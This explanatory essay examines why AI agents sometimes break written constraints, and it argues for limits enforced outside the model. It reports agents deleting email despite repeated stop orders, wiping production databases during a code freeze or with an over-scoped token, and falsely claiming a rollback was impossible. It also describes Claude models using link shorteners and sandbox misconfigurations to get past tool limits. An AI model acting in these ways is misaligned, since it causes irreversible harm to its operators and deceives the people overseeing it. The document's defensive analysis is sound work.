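# Relying on written instructions that AI agents usually, but not always, follow

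## Written constraints on AI agents and three cases where they failed

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as running commands, editing files or sending email. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent works towards goals its user has set, with a degree of autonomy that varies between deployments. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent, instructs it and answers for what it does. Most operators limit their agents through written constraints, which are instructions in ordinary language such as "ask before spending money" or "leave the live database alone". Agents usually follow these constraints, but not always, and by 2026 they had access to enough mailboxes, servers and company records for the exceptions to matter.

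In a case that became famous in February 2026, the open-source agent OpenClaw started deleting emails from the main account of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, without her approval. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to". The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test mailbox, according to her posts in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The programmer Simon Willison describes a screenshot in which Yue ordered the agent to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 pm, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent went on issuing commands, including one with a comment about looping until everything old was gone. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it and killed the processes.

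Windows Central reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes the researcher Kate Crawford telling an audience in Barcelona that it had deleted the "entire inbox", which goes further than the evidence. In the posts the press quoted, Yue did not say whether she got the emails back. She said her real inbox was so large that the agent's software had to shorten its record of the session, and her instruction was lost in the process. That explanation is plausible, but Yue acknowledged another possibility. Before the incident, she had removed every line she could find in the agent's configuration files telling it to be proactive, and she said she might have missed one.

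### How a written constraint reaches the model

An operator can put a constraint in the system prompt, the text that comes before any conversation. A constraint can also go in a rules file, which the agent's software loads alongside the project, or appear in the conversation, as Yue's did. In each case it becomes part of the context, the single long text that the model uses to produce its next step, which also contains the task, the earlier messages and the results of every tool call. Markers in the context separate the system prompt from the user's messages, and developers train models to give the system prompt more weight. Because the model learns this priority in training, it can fail like any other learned behavior.

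From the context the model computes a score for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. A token *i* with score *z<sub>i</sub>* gets

*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>* / *T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>* / *T*),

where *T*, the temperature, controls how widely the probability spreads over the candidates. Software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats. When the text that builds up has the form of a command, the program around the model executes it.

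A sentence such as "do not delete anything" therefore works by lowering the scores of tokens that lead towards a deletion. It may lower them a great deal, but it does not bring their probability to zero, since the exponential of any finite number is positive. Many products discard the least likely tokens before drawing one, and at a temperature of zero the software always takes the top-scoring token, which removes chance. Even then, the sentence is not a rule that the computer executes, because which command scores highest still depends on the whole context, and one more email or a differently worded error message can change the result.

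The rest of the context often makes an agent more likely to break a written constraint. The operator has asked for a task, and developers train agents to finish tasks. When a login fails or a table is empty, the agent is likely to try to fix the problem, and the most likely fix may be one the constraint forbids. A constraint that seems complete to its writer may also not cover the case at hand, and then the outcome depends on how the model interprets it.

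A different failure occurs in long sessions, when the constraint drops out of the context altogether. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so as a session nears that limit, the agent's software replaces the older part with a shorter summary, a step called compaction. A seven-word proviso followed by a large volume of email can easily be left out of the summary, and it then no longer affects what the agent does. Tom's Hardware says that in Yue's case the agent kept a partial memory of the order and a fully intact main task. It also notes that OpenClaw has a memory file whose contents survive compaction. Yue had put her constraint in the conversation, where compaction could remove it. Her weeks of testing could not have revealed this because, by her account, the size of the real inbox triggered the compaction.

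Unlike a written instruction, a correctly set file permission holds whatever the model produces. This kind of limit is external enforcement. On a Unix-type computer, a program can delete a file only if its user account has write permission on the folder that holds the file. The operating system checks the permission each time the program requests a deletion, and either deletes the file or returns an error, regardless of the reason for the request or the length of the session.

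### Adherence and reliance

An agent may follow a written constraint on some occasions and break it on others, so a rate describes its adherence better than a yes or no. The adherence rate is the share of runs, or of occasions to break the constraint, in which the agent follows it. The violation rate, *q*, is one minus the adherence rate. Counting runs can give a very different rate from counting occasions. If an agent breaks a constraint on 1% of occasions, and a run contains fifty independent occasions, the chance of a run with no violation is 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 60%. The agent's violation rate is then 1% per occasion and about 40% per run.

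Incident reports cannot supply these rates. Wang and colleagues assembled 695 incidents from two public repositories, but people don't file reports when an agent waits for approval as asked. Measuring the rates requires controlled tests. In one such test, the AuthorizationBench study, agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026).

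Reliance is what an operator does because they expect the constraint to hold, such as granting access, skipping checks or not making backups. Trust is the belief behind that behaviour, and calibrated trust matches how reliable the system really is. An operator over-relies when they depend on the constraint more than its adherence rate justifies, given the harm a violation would do. Someone who approves two hundred harmless file edits one by one, with an agent that almost never breaks its instructions, is under-relying and wasting time. Older research on automation calls these two errors misuse and disuse. Yue described her own over-reliance when she wrote that she "got overconfident" after the weeks on the test inbox, which is close to what automation researchers call complacency.

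### Replit and the code freeze

Seven months before the incident with Yue's inbox, Jason Lemkin lost a database despite having put a constraint in writing and repeated it. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who work in business software. In July 2025 he was building an app with the coding agent of Replit, a company whose customers create software by describing what they want, and posting about it daily. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* recounts that by 17 July, the eighth day, he was complaining that the agent covered up bugs with fake data and reports. On 18 July he announced that it had deleted the production (live) database.

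The project's rules file, replit.md, prohibited any change without explicit permission and required the agent to show every proposed change first, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. Lemkin had also declared a "code and action freeze", and SaaStr counts eleven separate warnings in capital letters. The freeze consisted only of written instructions, although Fortune (2025) describes it as a protective measure to prevent changes to production systems. In most software companies, the release system enforces a freeze by rejecting changes, but SaaStr later said that a true freeze "was simply impossible within Replit's architecture".

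At the time, Replit used one database for previews, testing and live data, and the agent could write to it during development. Lemkin's team had not realised this. When some queries came back empty, the agent ran `npm run db:push`. In projects of this type, that command typically changes a database to match the structure defined in the code, which can delete data. Records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies were lost. The data were real, though heise online notes that the app was a demonstration. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

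Lemkin then asked about recovery, and the agent wrongly answered that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work". Press accounts differ on how the data came back. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered them manually, while heise online mentions a backup that he could import. Replit's documentation, as quoted by The Stack, had listed database changes as covered by a rollback, and Masad explained that the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documents. Lemkin had therefore relied on the agent twice, once to keep to the freeze and once to describe the damage. He told Fortune that he would do the second part differently, by challenging what the agent told him.

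Replit's main remedy was to separate the development database from the live one automatically and restrict the agent to the development database by default. The company also improved its rollback tools and started work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without it being able to change anything. Better access to the documentation was the only remedy that worked through the model's context.

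### PocketOS and the access token

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings and vehicles. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes how an agent deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026. The agent was the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and it was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It met a credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. This required an access token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then made one call to Railway's programming interface, which in nine seconds deleted the live database and the backups on the same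 volume.

The constraint's wording is less clear than the retellings suggest. The rule that the agent quoted afterwards, which Crane says is consistent with Cursor's system prompt and his own project rules, forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a tool for tracking versions of code, so deleting a volume at a hosting company is not a git command, though it is far more destructive than any of them. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, widens the rule to destructive commands in general, which most readers would say was its point. Another rule, which contained an expletive, was never to guess. It covers the case more directly, but an agent that mistakes its assumption for a fact would not see that the rule applies. PocketOS is therefore a weaker example than Replit of an agent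 breaking a plain prohibition, but a good example of how much a written constraint leaves to interpretation.

The external enforcement in this case was also set up badly. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could delete anything. He wrote that Railway's tokens had no scopes. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies that tokens could be restricted to as little as a single project, but concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make this choice obvious and that Crane's token had the maximum access possible. Railway's dashboard delayed deletions for 48 hours so that customers could change their minds, but the older interface that the agent called had no such delay. Crane told ABC News, "I thought we were protected", but neither the written instruction nor the limits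 he assumed the token had prevented the deletion.

Accounts of the recovery conflict, mostly because people wrote them at different times. When Crane published his post on the Saturday, PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup and his staff were reconstructing later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On the Sunday he reported that Railway had recovered the data. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both say this took thirty minutes once they were in contact. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reproduces Crane's message of relief, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back. The data came from disaster backups that Railway keeps offsite. Chandler, writing on 4 May, still gave the three-month-old backup as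 the outcome, and SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) says the restoration took about an hour. The people who did the work are the better authority. The incident disrupted PocketOS for a weekend, and its customers had to serve drivers on the Saturday morning without knowing who had booked.

Yue saw her agent going wrong and could run for the computer, but Crane's incident took only nine seconds, which was too fast to intervene. Wang and colleagues found the same variation across their incidents. They found that what a person can see, stop and undo depends on how the operator has deployed the agent as well as on the model.

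### What the agents wrote afterwards

Each of the three agents apologized, and much of the coverage treated the apologies as confessions. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked". The one at PocketOS listed the principles it had violated, and Crane presented the list as "the agent on the record, in writing". The list deserves less weight than that, because a model asked why it did something generates a likely reply from the transcript and the question, just as it generates all its other text. The transcript includes the earlier command and any reasoning the agent wrote down at the time, but not the computation that made the command likely. An angry question from someone who has just lost a database makes a contrite answer likely, whatever led the agent to issue the command.

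SmarterArticles reports that when Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it answered, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it." Her theory was that compaction had removed the instruction. Either some trace of it had survived, or the agent was echoing her question, which restated the instruction. We can't tell which from the reply. The agent also promised that it would not happen again. That promise alone gives no assurance, but the agent did write the rule into its memory file, which could change its later behaviour.

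The Replit agent's explanations are doubtful for a more direct reason, since the agent admitted the deletion but also gave a false account of the rollback. Vanlightly's *Remediation* argues that whatever leads an agent into an error may also spoil its attempts to repair it, and the same caution applies to its explanations. These explanations can still be useful. The PocketOS agent could quote a rule at length, so the rule was probably in its context all along, and forgetting is an unlikely explanation in that case. The command logs and the hosting company's records are the evidence to rely on for what happened, though not for why.

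### Three views of what operators should do

Operators and researchers draw three lessons from cases like these. The first is that any limit that matters belongs in permissions and other software outside the model. Crane had reached this view some thirty hours after the deletion, saying "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing", and SecureWorld also advises treating written rules as guidance. Supporters of measurement answer that engineers routinely use imperfect components, and that an operator who knows how often an agent follows an instruction can rely on it as far as that rate and the stakes allow. Others would keep the written instruction and add a reviewer, either a person or a second model, that checks each proposed action before it runs and can block it. Much of the disagreement is over three questions. The first is how often written constraints hold, and whether that rate changes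 as the inbox grows. The second is whether operators' trust matches the actual rate. If it doesn't, measurement is of little use, and a human reviewer who has watched an agent behave well for weeks may have stopped looking closely. The third is when a constraint that usually holds does more harm than having none, because it leads the operator to grant access they would otherwise have withheld.

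## The view that limits should be enforced outside the model

People who hold this view regard a written constraint as a request, however firmly the operator words it, because the agent can give an urgent task more weight or work from a bad summary that omits the constraint. They consider a request adequate where an occasional failure would do little harm. Where a single failure could close a business, they think the operator should set up the agent's environment so that the forbidden action fails even if the agent attempts it.

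Security organisations were giving this advice before Yue lost her emails. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses. In *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry on its list for large language models (LLMs), it tells developers not to use the system prompt as a security control. Critical checks such as authorisation "must not be delegated to the LLM", because they have to be deterministic and auditable, and current models are poorly suited to that. In one example, a bank chatbot's system prompt contains a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. An attacker who discovers the limit can try to get the chatbot to ignore it, and only a check in the bank's payment system would reliably stop a transfer over the limit.

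*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, makes a similar argument. It was written by a technical director who signs as David C, and it concerns prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as the line "approve this CV for interview" in a CV. Engineers largely solved SQL injection, an older attack of this type, by making databases treat whatever a user types as data and never as a command. David C doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent fix, because a model only predicts the next token and has no built-in distinction between data and instructions. He therefore advises designers to assume that attackers can fool the model, and to use safeguards that contain no model to limit what the system can do. He also passes on a rule from an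 exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party. Under this rule, an agent reading strangers' emails could not delete any of Yue's.

The cases of Yue, Lemkin and Crane involved no attacker, but the advice still applies to them, because a limit on what an agent can do works regardless of why the agent attempts a harmful action. According to David C, an injection can do at most as much damage as an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools. The agent's own mistakes have the same upper bound.

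Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposes in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (October 2026) that companies treat models like staff with access to sensitive systems, who can make mistakes or be compromised without being malicious. He wants containment that works whether or not a model has the right values. He writes that the controls on what a model can access and do "must sit outside the model", citing a security principle from the 1970s that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. In his view, the best system is the one that "enables us to trust the model the least". Microsoft sells software for managing permissions, so the advice suits its business, but OWASP and the British agency give much the same advice without that interest. The consultant Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, draws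 a comparison with banking, where analysts do not get signing rights on the treasury account just because they are brilliant.

### Enforcing "do not delete until I say so"

Yue's instruction is a good test of the view because it is short and fairly clear, and the agent broke it. Several mechanisms could have enforced some or all of it.

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. Yue wanted suggestions first and deletions later, and an agent needs only read permission to make suggestions. OWASP recommends separate agents for tasks that need different levels of access. One agent could read the inbox and list candidates for deletion, and a second agent, or an ordinary program, could delete the messages Yue approved.

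Operators usually enforce least privilege with the access token. The agent's software presents the token with each request, and the mail service checks what it permits. If the token permits only reading, the service returns an error for any request to delete. A narrowly scoped token might cover one mailbox and expire at the end of the session. The operator also has to keep broader tokens, like the one at PocketOS, out of the agent's reach.

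A read-only token rules out tasks that involve changing data. For those tasks, the agent can read from the live system and make its changes in a separate copy, and a person or a release system later merges the changes. Replit did something similar when it separated its development and live databases after Lemkin's loss. Working in a copy protects the live data from destruction, but confidential records can still leak because the copy contains them too. The copy also goes out of date.

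With delayed deletion, the service hides an item at once and erases it only after a set period. The operator can object during that period, which is often easier than approving every deletion in advance. The delay has to cover every way of deleting an item, and Railway's did not. An agent that can empty the trash folder can also bypass the delay.

Backups are the last resort, and they belong in an account that the agent has no credentials for. PocketOS recovered because Railway kept copies offsite. A backup restores only what existed when someone made it, so PocketOS's own backup, which was three months old, was of limited use.

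Unlike these mechanisms, a check in the tool layer can enforce the "until I say so" part of Yue's instruction. The agent sends each request to a small program that holds the real token, instead of contacting the mail service directly. When the request is a deletion, the program forwards it only if every message is on a list of approved deletions, and otherwise returns an error. Yue would add messages to the list by pressing a button in an app that the agent cannot operate. If the program accepted the word "approved" from the agent instead, the agent could write it without her consent. Yue also has to approve particular messages, or her consent to deleting ten newsletters would cover two hundred other emails. The list is outside the model's context, so compaction does not affect it. Even if the agent's summary lost Yue's instruction, the program would still reject deletions she had not approved.

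The principle Nadella cites applies to this program too. If the agent can run commands on the same computer under the same user account, it may be able to read the real token from the program's files and call the mail service itself. The program therefore needs its own account or, better, its own machine.

A simple calculation shows why supporters think the extra work pays. Suppose an agent attempts a forbidden deletion on a share *q* of occasions, and the occasions are independent. With an instruction alone, the chance of at least one deletion in *n* occasions is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Now add a check, with a probability *m* that the operator has set it up wrongly and it stops nothing. The chance of a deletion becomes

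*m* × [1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>],

which never exceeds *m*. If *q* is 1% and *m* is 5%, the instruction alone gives a 40% chance of a deletion after 50 occasions and 99% after 500. With the check the figures are 2% and just under 5%. These inputs are invented, and *m* can grow as people change the settings. But with an instruction alone, the risk keeps adding up as the agent works, while a correctly configured check is as good on the five-hundredth occasion as on the first.

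### Experiments with enforced rules

Checks like Yue's approval list depend on the order of events, and computer scientists have a formal language for that, linear temporal logic (LTL), which dates from 1977. In LTL her instruction could be written as

¬*delete* W *approve*,

where ¬ means "not" and W, the "weak until", means that the left side must hold unless and until the right side happens. A program called a monitor updates the formula after each step. If approval comes first, the constraint is satisfied and the monitor has nothing more to check. If a deletion comes first, the constraint is broken. Otherwise the formula stays as it was, whether the session has run for ten steps or ten thousand. Writing the formula also brings out an ambiguity that is easy to miss in English, since this version lifts the ban for good after a single approval. An operator who wants approval for each message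 needs a stricter rule: for every message *x*, ¬*delete*(*x*) W *approve*(*x*).

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) used rules of this kind to compare agents that had only instructions with agents that also had a program checking their tool calls. The twelve types of task used arithmetic tools with meaningless names, such as "tool_a", so that general knowledge would help little. The prompt described a procedure in ordinary language that took between 2 and 50 tool calls to follow. Each run's compliance score, from 0 to 1, was the weighted share of rules the agent followed.

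Seven open-weight models each did 360 runs in three settings. In the unaided setting, the software scored the run afterwards and did not intervene. Under block-and-warn, it checked each call before it ran, blocked any that broke a rule and sent the agent a warning. The agent could override the block by immediately repeating the call unchanged. Soft-block had no override, and ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule.

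| Model | Unaided | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

The average score was 0.76 unaided, 0.85 under block-and-warn, and 0.75 under soft-block. Block-and-warn helped five of the seven models and slightly hurt the other two, which were already doing well. Elkoussy and Perez write that soft-block was the worst setting for four models, but by their scores it was the worst for three.

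The soft-block result is weaker evidence against strict enforcement than it seems, because the score covers steps the agent should have taken as well as steps it should have avoided. A run that ends early loses points for everything left undone. An operator like Yue cares whether a forbidden call ran, and soft-block stopped every call that the check recognised as forbidden. Block-and-warn scored better but gave a weaker guarantee, because a blocked call would have run if the agent tried it again, though agents rarely did. That risk is acceptable for a step taken out of order, but not for deleting a database.

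In the unaided runs, a correct result was also poor evidence of compliance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of its tool calls. In a separate experiment, Elkoussy and Perez asked three models where to find particular functions and classes in public Python projects. In one version of the prompt, they told the models to answer only from what they had retrieved, or to decline. With this instruction, the share of answers in which every name, path and number had appeared in a tool result rose from zero to 3.7% for Qwen3.5-397B and from 1.6% to 13.1% for Gemma-4-31B. Most of the gain for both models came from refusals. This text matching is crude, but a second model that judged the same runs accepted even fewer answers as supported.

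Training helped more than that instruction did. When Elkoussy and Perez trained a small Qwen model using the compliance score as a reward, its average score on the full set of tasks rose from 0.56 to 0.78. This large gain still left the model well short of the reliability an operator would want for an irreversible action.

Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, tried to steer agents away from violations before they happened. Their agents delivered packages by truck, cooked meals in a text game and carried out simulated science tasks, with the constraints repeated in the prompt at every step. A labeller turned each step into simple true-or-false statements, such as whether the agent had picked up an object, and a monitor updated the LTL formulas. The system then sampled possible continuations to estimate the chance of a violation within the next three steps.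 Above a set threshold, it intervened in one of three ways:

- It generated five candidate actions and chose the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- It added a reminder to the prompt about the rule at risk.
- It took the next action from a copy of the model that had instructions to obey the constraints and no task to complete.

Each method had 40 runs in each environment. For every combination of model and environment, at least one intervention lowered the violation rate with no significant loss in task performance. The baseline agents saw the rules at every step and still broke some, so forgetting cannot fully explain the violations. However, Alamdari and colleagues deliberately avoided models so strong that they would rarely break the rules, and the size of the improvement varied. All three interventions also leave the final action to a model, so they make violations less likely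 but still possible, whereas Yue's approval list would have rejected the violating call.

The same paper supports leaving the record-keeping to a program. When Alamdari and colleagues asked models whether one event had eventually followed another in a log, smaller models began to lose accuracy once about ten steps separated the two, and fell to near chance as the gap grew. The strongest models handled that question but declined in a similar way on a more complicated one. If its labels are correct, a monitor does not make these mistakes, however far apart the events are.

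### What Anthropic and OpenAI did after their own incidents

AI developers have more say over how their models behave than any operator does, yet two of them turned to external limits. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four ways its Claude models overstepped. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool, which retrieves web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the security incidents it had reported in July and September. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed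 Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company cut live web access for internal evaluations.

The link-shortening case shows that a limit enforced in software can still fail. The fetch tool's limits were already outside the model, and Claude found a route they did not cover. Cutting the connection is much less selective, but it doesn't require anyone to have anticipated link shorteners.

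OpenAI made a similar change two weeks later. *Securing our frontier model training environment* announced offline environments for training and evaluating the company's most advanced models. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, connects the decision to a series of incidents. According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026), the company cited the current limits of alignment research, monitoring systems and internet security. In other words, OpenAI did not think good training and close monitoring would be enough for this work.

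On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* placed the change within a larger scheme of sandboxes (closed computing environments), alignment tests, monitoring and safeguards that block actions. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, and a separate mechanism can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. PocketOS, by comparison, lost its database in nine seconds. An emergency stop is useful against an agent that keeps going, as Yue's did, but only a limit already in place can prevent a single destructive call.

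These measures may not suit operators. OpenAI points out that models in development may not have finished their safety training, and that it tests them in ways that differ from how customers use released models. A laboratory can also train a model without access to the live internet, but an email agent needs access to email to do its job.

### Cost, misconfiguration and rules that cannot be coded

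Enforcing limits outside the model takes more work than writing an instruction, because someone has to write each rule and revise it when the tools change. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that in real deployments this work falls to people who know the field, and that their study did not examine how such people make mistakes. Some operators cannot do the work at all, as with Lemkin's code freeze on Replit. Strict limits also block useful actions. For example, an agent that may not write to the live database cannot repair it. Elkoussy and Perez also warn that stopping an agent partway through a transaction may leave a system in an inconsistent state, for instance with a customer charged and no order on record.

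These drawbacks are a good argument against enforcing every limit, but a much weaker one against enforcing a few limits on actions that nobody can undo. A coding agent's edits to files under version control need little protection, because the operator can reverse them. Deleting the only copy of a database is rare, so requiring approval for it would seldom slow anyone down.

Misconfiguration is a harder objection to answer. Crane's access token was far broader than he knew, and laboratories with specialist staff make comparable errors. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes security tests in which Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the open internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and another attacked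 a real company's website in four separate runs. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that a later search found further sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox.

In those security tests, people relied on a written statement that was false and a barrier that was missing. An operator who believes in a barrier may also take risks they would otherwise avoid, and Alamdari and colleagues warn that overconfidence in monitoring could lead companies to deploy unsafe systems. But a permission is much easier to test than a written instruction. The operator can use the agent's own token to attempt a forbidden deletion on a disposable item and see whether the service returns an error. The result should hold for that token and that type of request until someone changes the settings. Such a test on Crane's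 token would have exposed the problem in a minute, whereas Yue's weeks of testing did not expose hers. Operators do have to run the test and repeat it after changes, which is why Nadella asks for continuous testing that includes failures and attacks.

The limits of enforcement are clearest with an instruction such as "archive only what is unimportant". A program can compare senders, dates and sizes, but whether an email is important depends on what it means. An operator can have a model label each message and let a program act on the labels, much as the monitors of Alamdari and colleagues do. The program then applies its rules exactly, but the model can still mislabel a message. Alamdari and colleagues prove that their monitor's verdicts are correct assuming the labeller never errs, and they accept that a vague requirement may be hard to express as a formula.

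A limit enforced in code can also have the same gaps as the written instruction it replaces. A filter that implemented PocketOS's rule against destructive git commands would have allowed the agent's call to Railway. Listing the permitted operations and rejecting all others is safer because it covers dangers that nobody foresaw, but it also blocks some harmless requests.

An operator could let the agent archive emails in the inbox but not delete them, limit it to fifty messages a day, and exempt mail from named people. If the agent then archived an important email by mistake, the operator would only have to search the archive for it. The agent would still decide which of the other emails are unimportant, and no permission setting can make it decide well.

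## The view that reliance should follow the measured adherence rate

Supporters of measurement observe that every safeguard fails sometimes. Employees forget instructions, and Crane's access token gave his agent far more power than he knew. They judge a written constraint by how often it fails and whether that is rare enough for the stakes.

Aircraft engineers reason in much the same way about failures that kill people. The best-known requirement for civil airliners allows fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) notes that, even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure over thirty years. It also notes that surgery fails often enough that a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk.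 By the same reasoning, an agent that sends an email without approval once in 2,000 occasions is safer than a human assistant who does it once in 200.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) apply this thinking to agents in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They suggest that an organisation could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before it moves an agent from a closed pilot to real work, and that the requirements should rise with the agent's autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its output, but they would not accept it working alone. They want measurement to complement human oversight and sandboxed testing, so they do not go as far as the pure form of the view, which holds that a good enough rate makes other limits unnecessary.

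### What to measure

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four dimensions, which they found recurring in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions. Robustness is whether it copes when a tool times out, a data format changes or a user rephrases the request. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety covers how often the agent breaks constraints and how serious the consequences are.

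To measure consistency, they run each task several times and record the share of runs that succeed, *p<sub>t</sub>* for task *t*. Outcome consistency is then the average over all *T* tasks of

(2*p<sub>t</sub>* − 1)<sup>2</sup>.

A task that always succeeds or always fails contributes 1 to the consistency score, and a task that succeeds half the time contributes 0. Rabanser and colleagues apply the formula to task success. If an operator applied it to a written constraint, with *p<sub>t</sub>* as the adherence rate, an agent that never complies would score 1, the same as an agent that always does, while an agent that complies 99% of the time would score only 0.96. These scores are correct for a measure of repeatability, because an agent that ignores an instruction every time behaves the same way every time. But a high consistency score is no reason to rely on a constraint until the operator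 also knows whether the agent usually follows it or usually ignores it.

The study ran each task five times, which is enough to expose an agent that behaves erratically but far too few to find rare violations. An agent that breaks a constraint in 1% of runs will complete all five without a violation 95% of the time.

The measure an operator needs is the one that Rabanser and colleagues call compliance. If *v<sub>i</sub>* is the set of constraints that the agent broke in run *i*, compliance over *N* runs is

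*S*<sub>comp</sub> = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> **1**[*v<sub>i</sub>* = ∅],

where the bracket counts as 1 when the set is empty and 0 otherwise. This is the adherence rate per run, for all the constraints taken together. A run in which the agent breaks three constraints counts the same as a run in which it breaks one.

Compliance doesn't measure how severe a violation is, so the study adds a harm score. Each run with a violation gets a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether its worst violation is of low, medium or high severity. The overall safety score is one minus the product of the violation rate and the average weight. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 10% of runs therefore scores 0.975, the same as an agent that commits a high-severity violation in 2.5% of runs.

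Few operators would be indifferent between those two agents. The weights make a severe violation four times as bad as a minor one, but losing a database can be thousands of times as bad as misfiling an email. The study accounts for part of this problem by leaving safety out of its overall reliability score, because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. An operator can improve on general-purpose weights by using the actual harm from each kind of violation.

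### Expected loss and the price of a check

Suppose an agent does *n* tasks a year, breaks a constraint in a share *q* of them, and each violation costs *L*. The expected loss is

*n* × *q* × *L*.

If an agent performs 5,000 tasks a year and follows an instruction in 99.8% of them, the operator should expect ten violations a year. Those violations cost $500 if each one is a misfiled invoice that costs $50 of a clerk's time, but $2 million if each one destroys records worth $200,000, even though the agent, the instruction and the adherence rate are the same.

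The operator can compare these losses with the cost of external enforcement. Suppose a check in the tool layer costs $10,000 a year to build and maintain. At $50 a violation, the check costs twenty times what it could save. It breaks even at $1,000 a violation, and at $200,000 it saves 200 times its cost. If there is a 5% chance that the check is set up wrongly and stops nothing, the expected saving at $200,000 a violation falls to 190 times its cost.

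The same calculation gives the violation rate above which the check saves money, which is the cost of the check divided by *n* × *L*. For the $50 violation this rate is 4%, so the operator could skip the check even if the agent committed violations twenty times as often as the one in the example. For the $200,000 violation it is 0.001%, or one task in 100,000.

These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on how much the check costs. If a mail service offers read-only tokens, an operator may be able to enforce a limit with an hour's work. If that hour costs $100, enforcement is better even for the misfiled invoices, provided the agent can do its job with read access. The case for relying on a measured rate is strongest where enforcement is expensive, blocks useful work or isn't available, as with Lemkin's code freeze on Replit.

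An expected loss is also an average, and it suits losses that an operator can absorb many times over. Forty violations a year at $50 each have an expected cost of $2,000, and so does a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $200,000. A company with $150,000 in the bank could pay for the forty violations but would not survive losing $200,000. For a loss of that kind, the operator needs to know the chance that it happens even once.

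### How small rates accumulate

For independent tasks, this chance is again 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At a violation rate of 1%, it reaches 50% after 69 tasks and 63% after 100.

| Violation rate per task | 100 tasks | 1,000 tasks | 5,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
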